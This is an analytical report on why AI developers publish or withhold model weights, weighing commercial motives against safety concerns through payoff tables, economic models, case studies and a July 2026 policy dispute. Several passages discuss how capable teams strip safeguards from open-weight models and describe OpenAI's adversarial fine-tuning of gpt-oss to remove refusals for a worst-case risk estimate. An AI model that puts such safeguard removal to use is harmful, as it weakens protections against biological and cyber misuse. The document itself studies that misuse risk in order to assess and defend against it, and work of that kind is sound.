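
gain from release > share of margin lost × margin

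| Position | Margin | Margin lost | Gain from release | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months behind | $10 million | $6 million | $40 million | +$34 million |
| One month behind | $200 million | $120 million | $60 million | −$60 million |
| In the lead | $1,000 million | $600 million | $80 million | −$520 million |

The company publishes its model weights when it is a year behind the frontier but has stopped by the time it is one month behind, because the margin from selling the model grows much faster than the gain from releasing it. Customers pay much more for one of the best models, while a free model that is already popular attracts only somewhat more users and recruits when it improves.

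The company one month behind would break even on publishing if it lost 30% of its $200 million margin, or $60 million. A licence that makes large hosting companies pay might reduce the loss to 20%, or $40 million, which would make publishing profitable. A shortage of computers could also reduce the loss, as it probably did for Moonshot. The leader would break even at a loss of only 8%, so it would need a much tighter licence. The company twelve months behind would do better to publish even if it lost its whole margin.

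Selling a complementary product can also make releasing a model's weights profitable. Suppose the company one month behind has a cloud business, and a popular free model brings that business another $100 million a year. The company now gains $160 million from the release, more than the $120 million it loses.

A competitor's decision matters too. If another developer publishes a model as good as that of the company one month behind, that company's margin falls to $60 million even if it stays closed, because its customers have a free alternative. Publishing would cost it $36 million. The gain from publishing would also fall, perhaps to $40 million, because its model would no longer be the only good free one. It would still come out $4 million ahead. The leader can't be in this position, because by definition nobody else has published a model as good as its own.

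### What the formal models add

Economists and computer scientists have modeled this trade-off more carefully. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medicine. A regulator first sets a threshold for calling a model open and a penalty for falling short. The developer and specialist then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

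| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *w* | Openness, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public) |
| *A* | The model's performance before the specialist improves it |
| *B* | Its performance afterwards, which also equals the revenue it earns |
| *d* | The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model |
| *e* | The developer's gain in reputation from openness |
| *c* | The cost of running the model |
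| *t* | The regulator's threshold for an open model |
| *p* | The penalty, which applies only if *w* is below *t* |

With ordinary letters in place of the original Greek ones, the developer's payoff is:

*B*(*ew* + *d*(1 − *w*)) − *Aw* − *cB*(1 − *w*) − *p*

In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, a developer that makes a model more open gains reputation but loses revenue. It also spends more on preparing the release and less on running the model, because users run it themselves. The main result is that developers prefer to keep strong models closed, even when openness would greatly improve their reputation. They may partly open a weak model, because it earns little until a specialist improves it, and a specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. The paper gives the example of Google, which releases weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

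The penalty that would just persuade a developer to meet the threshold shows how strongly performance matters. If the specialist's improvements are small enough to ignore, it is:

*p* = *tA*(1 + *d* − *e* − *c*)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the developer's revenue share is 0.5, the reputation gain is 0.15 and the running cost is 0.01. A model with a performance of 1 then needs a penalty of 0.67, and a model twice as good needs twice the penalty.

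Much of this reluctance, however, comes from the model's assumption that the cost of preparing an open release rises in proportion to performance. That cost is the 1 inside the brackets, and without it the penalty for the weaker model falls from 0.67 to 0.17. Qiu and colleagues justify the cost by citing the need to write documentation and manage safety risks. A developer that posts its weights with a short report and little testing would pay far less than they assume.

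Qiu and colleagues' model also leaves out competing developers, a limitation they acknowledge, so it considers only how well a developer's own AI performs. People can now download models far better than GPT-3, which OpenAI kept closed in 2020. If only a model's own performance mattered, companies would close more of their models every year as AI improved. How much a developer can charge depends on how much better its model is than the free alternatives.

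Habibi's study compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. Models with a 10-point lead on a 100-point benchmark were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly than models level with the best open one. For example, if a developer had a 50% chance of openly releasing a model with no lead, its chance with a 10-point lead would be about 40%.

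That supports the commercial explanation, but the study compares models, so it doesn't show that any developer changed its policy. It also measures a developer's lead over open models, not its distance from the frontier. The two usually move together, but in July 2026 Alibaba was moving up the rankings when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Alibaba's lead over the best open model disappeared.

Habibi also found that large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish a model than other for-profit companies. His theory predicts that a company's willingness to publish first rises and then falls with its size, measured by its share of all the products that could use the model. A small company has few products to improve and wants to sell access immediately, while a company that owned most of the products could improve the model without outside help. Language models have so many uses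 that even Meta and Google each own only a modest share of these products, so they still benefit from outside work. The theory fits Meta's Llama years better than Google, which has just as many products and has kept Gemini closed.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a theoretical market in which a business customer gets better at using a developer's model over time, and a competing developer arrives later. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what the customer learns from using it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

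If customers learn little that is specific to one model, the developer can't keep them for long, so it is fully open and charges a high fee while it can. When they learn more, the developer benefits from restricting openness to stop them from leaving. When they learn a great deal, they are unlikely to leave anyway, so the developer can lower its fee and partly open up again.

A leader with loyal customers might therefore be more open than a company still trying to win them. Xu and colleagues mention Muse Spark and gpt-oss to show that companies change how open they are, but they don't test their theory on either. In their theory, the developer can also charge for a fully open model, so the conclusion applies less well to weights that anyone can download for free.

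### Publishing to slow down a leader

A company may also publish to hurt whoever is ahead, as lawyers and economists have long argued about patents. A patent office rejects an invention that is already known or obvious from earlier work. A firm that is losing a race for a patent can therefore publish its own research so that the leader's invention no longer looks new. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, credit the idea to the legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky, but add that the trailing firm should do this only if it has little chance of winning, because otherwise it may destroy a patent it could have had itself.

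Lichtman and colleagues thought the tactic would rarely work, because American law then favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply. A 2011 law reversed this, which made filing quickly much more important. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng found in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2025) that, after the change, companies that were slow to file patents in a field published more scientific papers in it, and the patent office rejected more of their competitors' applications as already known or obvious. So trailing companies do publish to block leaders, at least when the law makes it worthwhile.

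Interconnects argues that strong open models reduce the profits that closed laboratories can spend on their next models, and make investors value those laboratories less. A trailing developer could therefore slow the leaders by releasing its model's weights, although it is hard to show that any developer has done so for this reason.

The condition about having little chance of winning also applies. A developer that expects to lead soon has a reason to stop publishing weights even if it doesn't sell anything yet, because publishing would drive down the prices it hopes to charge. This could explain why Meta closed Muse Spark before it had a public API.

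Management scholars use the term selective revealing for when a company publishes some of its knowledge and keeps the rest. Alexy, George and Salter (2013), in *Cui Bono?*, argue that a company is more willing to do this when a competing technology threatens to replace its own. Netscape, for example, published essential parts of its products when Microsoft was driving its web browser out of the market. The drug company Merck put human gene sequences in a public database so that specialist firms couldn't monopolise information it needed for its medicines. Meta could have a similar reason to want good free models, because it would otherwise risk depending on a competitor's.

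Alexy and colleagues also expect companies to reveal more when they can separate what they publish from what they keep. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), a survey with 268 responses about embedded Linux, the version of Linux used in devices such as routers, found that firms published about half of the code they had written. Model weights are harder to divide than code. Developers tend instead to release the weights of some models and not others, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini, or to keep some features for paying customers, as Alibaba did with image input for Qwen3.8-Max.

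### Four predictions

If commercial motives explain the pattern, companies should release the weights of older models once customers have moved to better ones. Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.2 and xAI with Grok 2, but OpenAI has never released GPT-3's weights.

A commercial motive should also lead companies near the frontier to write licences that charge large competitors and let most other people use the model for free. Moonshot, Meta and Alibaba all do this, while DeepSeek released R1 without such a condition. These terms seem to have spread as the models improved. In July 2025, Willison (2025) found that only Kimi K2 among a group of strong new Chinese models had an unusual licence, while Alibaba and Z.ai used standard permissive ones.

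If the motive is commercial, newcomers should release their weights, since they need attention and have few customers. Stability AI and Mistral did, as did the American startup Thinking Machines with its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. But Anthropic and Moonshot began with closed models, so this prediction fits the record less well than the others.

Finally, a company should reopen if its motive is commercial and competitors give away models as good as its own. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Baidu said it had learned from DeepSeek. Google is the clearest exception. It kept Gemini closed even though Interconnects ranked it seventh among developers in July 2026, below Moonshot and Z.ai, which both publish their best models. Google expected to catch up once it released Gemini 4, and it may also have valued Gemini mainly as part of its own products.

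These predictions are much easier to make now than they would have been in 2022, and some of the events that support them also inspired the theories. The commercial explanation is consistent with most of the record, but that is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been.

### Leaders that open models, and founders with convictions

Leading firms can use openness too, so it isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Lichtman and colleagues show that a firm ahead in a patent race may reveal some of its research to persuade rivals to give up. The rivals learn how far behind they are, and the patent becomes less valuable to whoever wins. A leading AI developer can do something similar by giving away a weaker model, as Altman proposed in 2022, so that a new company has nothing to sell at that level.

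*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a theoretical study of research races, finds that a leader should not disclose its results if the remaining development is cheap and competition in the market is not too strong, because the other firm will carry on anyway and any disclosure only helps it. Habibi suggests that a company with a large lead could also hinder open developers. He thinks this is relevant to calls by big technology companies for regulation of open releases.

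Founders' convictions are harder to fit into the commercial explanation. Anthropic kept its first Claude models closed in 2023, though it was a young company competing with a much better-known one and, by the trailing-firm argument, should have published them. DeepSeek has kept its terms loose while other Chinese companies have tightened theirs. Conviction is the more plausible explanation when a company's commercial position changes but its policy doesn't. By that test, Zuckerberg's belief in openness looks fairly weak, since Meta stopped publishing its best models shortly before it began selling access to them.

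### Why do Chinese developers publish their weights?

In May 2026, RedMonk's *Open and Closed* compared 42 American models with 17 Chinese ones and classed 64% of the American models as closed, but none of the Chinese ones. The difference is real, but the sample exaggerates it, because it must have left out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, offered an explanation in a post on X on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. People have often quoted only parts of it. Krywko reports his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", and Interconnects discusses his claim that such models slow AI down by discouraging investment. onusoz (2026), who disagreed with Ball, reproduced the full post.

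In the original post, Ball was surprised that the Chinese government allowed such good models to be published. He attributed about 75% of this to strategic blindness about how powerful AI could become, and the other 25% to China's usual push for exports and its shortage of computers for serving customers. That shortage would make open weights partly an unintended result of American export controls. He thought the companies published their models partly for ideological reasons and partly because they were behind and knew that "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China".

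Ball used the computer shortage to explain the government's tolerance and the trailing-firm argument to explain the companies' behavior. His percentages are guesses, and he works for a company that competes with Moonshot. Evidence against his claim about customers appeared almost immediately, when demand for Kimi K3 forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers. Many people were evidently willing to pay, although it is unclear how many were outside China.

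Ball's claim that Moonshot was behind is better supported. He judged Kimi K3 to be about as good at programming as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the closed frontier and probably six, arguing that it likely does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka estimated about three months. If the longer estimates are right, Moonshot is a weaker counterexample to the idea that companies stop releasing weights as they near the frontier, because it hadn't got as close as its benchmark scores suggest.

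Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Krywko that Chinese laboratories "talk about" the computer shortage "all the time". By publishing K3, Moonshot could use computers that hosting companies had already paid for, while still selling subscriptions and API access. Krywko cautions that export controls don't fully explain why Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba could all have kept their models closed and served fewer people.

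Low trust abroad gives Chinese companies another reason to release weights. A foreign bank may refuse to send its data to a company in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers. This removes only some of the concern. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that people may not know what is in a model whose training they can't examine, and worried that it might send data back to its developer.

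Both explanations are commercial, but neither depends on being behind. A Chinese company that took the lead would still be short of computers and might struggle to win foreign customers' trust, so it could have reasons to keep publishing. If the shortage matters most, Chinese developers should start closing their best models when they get enough chips, even if they are still behind. Alibaba and Moonshot offer a rough comparison. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept its Max models closed for years, while Moonshot, with far fewer computers, has published its flagships since 2025. But a sudden shortage of computers hardly explains why Alibaba then published Qwen3.8-Max.

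## How far do safety concerns explain the closures?

Commercial motives can explain most of these closures, but several companies also cited safety concerns. A company can have a sound safety argument and still act for commercial reasons, so whether the danger is real and whether it changed what the company did are separate questions.

### The case for keeping weights private

A developer can't recall published weights or see how people use them, so it can do little about a dangerous ability that it discovers after release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies launched models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are much easier to remove from a model that people can download.

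Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove an open model's safeguards, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They add that the largest models need so much hardware that well-funded groups pose most of the danger. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

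The possible harm from releasing weights grows with capability, because a stronger model without safeguards could give a criminal more help. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. A developer that cares about safety should therefore become more reluctant to release weights as its models improve.

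### Marginal risk and the value to defenders

Supporters of open weights reply that a developer should consider the marginal risk of a release, not the total danger of the model. This is a good argument about a single release and a weaker one about a long series of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even if each looks acceptable. Suppose every new open model raises the total risk by 5%. After 15 releases the risk has roughly doubled:

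1.05^15 ≈ 2.08

The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. It may add a lot compared with the models people can already download, but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards they can get round. Zhang notes that developers' results are comparable only if they agree on a common baseline, and that agreeing on one is often hard.

Supporters also argue that open weights help defenders. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026, concedes that modified models are difficult to trace, but argues that security teams need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Researchers benefit too, since some work on how models reason requires direct access to the weights.

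Zhang doubts that defenders will have the advantage. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to guard against every method and can't yet fully trust AI tools with important systems. The balance probably differs by field. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the update within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

Keeping the best models closed can at least give society time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Defenders with access to the closed models could use those months to find and fix security flaws. A delay that short would help a country far less in preparing for a new disease.

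### Three tests of a company's motive

Three questions help to show whether safety drove a particular decision:

1. Did the developer name a danger threshold that the model had crossed?
2. Could people already download comparable weights?
3. Did the decision change when competition changed but the risk had not?

Answering yes to the first question supports the safety explanation, while answering yes to either of the others counts against it. The first question is a little unfair to older decisions, because published thresholds only became common after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a company could have been sincerely worried in 2020 without having one to cite.

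The third is hard to apply when a rival publishes weights, because this both creates competition and reduces marginal risk. It works better when a rival launches a closed product, which changes the competition but not what people can download.

| Decision | Threshold crossed? | Comparable weights public? | Changed with competition alone? | Safety explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays GPT-2, 2019 | None named | No | No, risk changed too | Plausible |
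| OpenAI closes GPT-3, 2020 | None named | Not until 2022 | Never reversed | Partial |
| OpenAI hides GPT-4's details, 2023 | None named | No | Probably | Weak |
| Google restricts papers, 2023 | None named | Doesn't apply | Yes | Weak |
| Stability AI adds fees, 2023 | None named | Yes | No, with its finances | Very weak |
| Meta closes Muse Spark, 2026 | Apparently, before safeguards | No | Unclear, both changed | Plausible |
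| Alibaba closes Qwen3.7-Max, 2026 | None named | Probably not | Unclear, both changed | Weak |

Safety concerns best explain OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which it released in full after other groups had shown that they could build similar models. They explain GPT-3 less well, because OpenAI kept the weights private even after BLOOM, a model of similar size, was publicly available. For GPT-4, Sutskever said that competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety.

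Google tightened its rule on publishing papers within months of ChatGPT's launch. By then a competitor had become much more threatening, though Google's research was no more dangerous than before.

**Stability AI** fails most clearly. It charged businesses for SDXL Turbo when anyone could still use SDXL for free.

Meta has a better case for citing safety. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment of a Meta model, probably Muse Spark, that mentions a "high risk" threshold before safeguards and calls the model "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. This assessment matches Wang's explanation of the April closure, and no open-weight model scored as high at the time. The release of a successor's weights in October doesn't settle the question, because both the risk and the competition had changed by then.

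Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May, then published the weights of the stronger Qwen3.8-Max in August. A fixed danger threshold can't explain that order, because the stronger model should have been more dangerous. A policy based on marginal risk could explain it, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in between. But there is no sign that Alibaba followed such a policy, and reporters attributed the spring closures to its need for revenue.

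Safety concerns are therefore a reasonable explanation for two of the seven decisions and a partial one for GPT-3. They are an especially weak explanation for the restrictions on papers and licences.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone altered it to cause harm. Developers had often reported only how reliably their models refused harmful requests as released, which shows little about what someone could do with an altered version.

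In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore altered the larger model so that it no longer refused requests, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They kept the altered versions private. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch.

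To assess the absolute risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with the closed model o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

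OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model stayed below "High" in both subjects. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

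The team compared the worst version of its own model with unaltered versions of competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. However, the team's training data was limited and most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues cautioned that a series of small steps could eventually carry open models past the threshold, and thought that even small models might cross it.

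The study shows how a safety rule can limit what a company publishes, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to publish anything. It also shows why a danger threshold affects open models more than closed ones. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product launched in July 2025, as "High" in biology, but could still sell it with safeguards that would not have protected a downloadable copy.

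### The dispute of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 started a political argument about the risks of open weights. Within days, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press describes the proposals as retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models.

American companies objected in a letter of 24 July, asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to treat every use of distillation as theft. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and later more than 250.

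Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to refuse. Signing required little of them, because the signatories asked the government to leave open models alone but didn't commit to publishing any themselves. Both companies went on selling closed models.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could do this with a secret model, so the danger did not depend on whether it published any weights.

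He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as intended. He thought open weights could make these problems worse, but that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the likely attackers aren't legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
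- cracking down on large-scale distillation
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. He thought attackers might benefit more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus but a defence would take years to put in place. He wanted to settle the question with tests rather than assumptions.

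Anthropic would gain from some of these measures. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks, a Trump adviser, see calls for scrutiny of open models as a way for large companies to entrench themselves. Mandatory tests could also be harder for open models to pass. The developer of a closed model can rely on filters and monitoring, while a realistic test of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. That would be a fair reason to treat open models differently, but doing so would also help companies that sell closed ones.

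But Amodei rejected the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and he wanted the tests to cover Anthropic's own models, so his position isn't simply a request for protection. Tech Policy Press similarly opposes both banning open models and exempting them from risk rules.

### Has any government made a developer withhold weights?

No known government rule has yet made a developer withhold model weights it had planned to publish. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments had mostly required companies to disclose how they manage these risks, without specifying which technical measures to take.

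American policy has mostly left open weights unrestricted. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and that May it said it would drop the rule. In August 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. Open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

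The most drastic American order affected closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for customers everywhere, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Such an order would not have stopped people from using a model they had already downloaded.

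China may go further, having proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not API access. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) adds that the draft targets models near the top of the rankings.

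If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could lead developers to withhold weights near the frontier more reliably than commercial motives have. A Chinese developer could then publish a middling model freely but would face controls as its models neared the frontier, though it could still sell API access abroad. However, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. It is also unclear how the draft would apply to weights that anyone can download.

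The proposal didn't stop releases immediately. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that people could download Z.ai's model while the catalogue was still a draft, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal. Since 16 October, China has required companies to register some technology transfers in advance, which is much less restrictive than banning them.

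### A safety framework for open-weight developers

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for managing the danger without giving up on open weights. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

Tse and colleagues set the boundaries by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope with the harm. They recommend lower danger thresholds for open models because more people can misuse them and developers have fewer ways to respond. They also want developers to test what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, as OpenAI did, instead of testing only the version they plan to release.

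Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help with cyberattacks. It is willing to host a model that scores below 70 but will publish the weights only if the score is below 55. It could then sell access to a model that scores 60 through an API but would keep the weights private. These numbers are invented, and the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be.

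Tse and colleagues match the amount of checking to a release's marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, a model that equals them needs standard tests, and a model well below them needs lighter checks. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to review the cumulative effect of their releases, which partly answers the objection that many small steps can add up to a large risk.

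One framework cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety checks. The company said it was worried that people could use the model for harm as well as good. GLM-5.3 was close to the frontier in September 2026, so this case suggests that safety concerns can delay the release of weights without preventing it. But Z.ai helped write the framework that praises its conduct, and developers don't have to follow it.

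*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes several levels of release and argues that evidence of safety, not ideology or commercial pressure, should decide how open a model is. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer has followed that principle, because the safest choice is often also the most profitable.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Companies worried about misuse and companies seeking revenue both want to host their models, monitor how customers use them and keep the weights private. Both have more reason to do so as their models improve, since a better model earns more and could cause more harm.

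The motive for a staged release is just as unclear. While Z.ai was checking GLM-5.3, it could offer an API that no other hosting company could match. The delay may have been necessary, but it was also commercially convenient, as was Meta's delay with Muse Spark 1.2.

People inside a company may not be able to separate the two motives either. Someone who sincerely believes a model is too dangerous to publish will persuade colleagues more easily if publishing it would also cost the company money. Safety concerns might then decide the matter only when acting on them is also profitable.

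Safety and commercial motives sometimes lead to different decisions. Safety concerns give a company little reason to hide an old model that others have already matched, or to suppress research showing where its own models fail. Yet OpenAI kept GPT-3 private after others had matched it, and researchers said that DeepMind held back unflattering results about Gemini. Safety can also require a company to give up sales. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It could have kept the weights private and still sold access to everyone, so protecting revenue doesn't explain the decision, though Anthropic may have benefited from the publicity.
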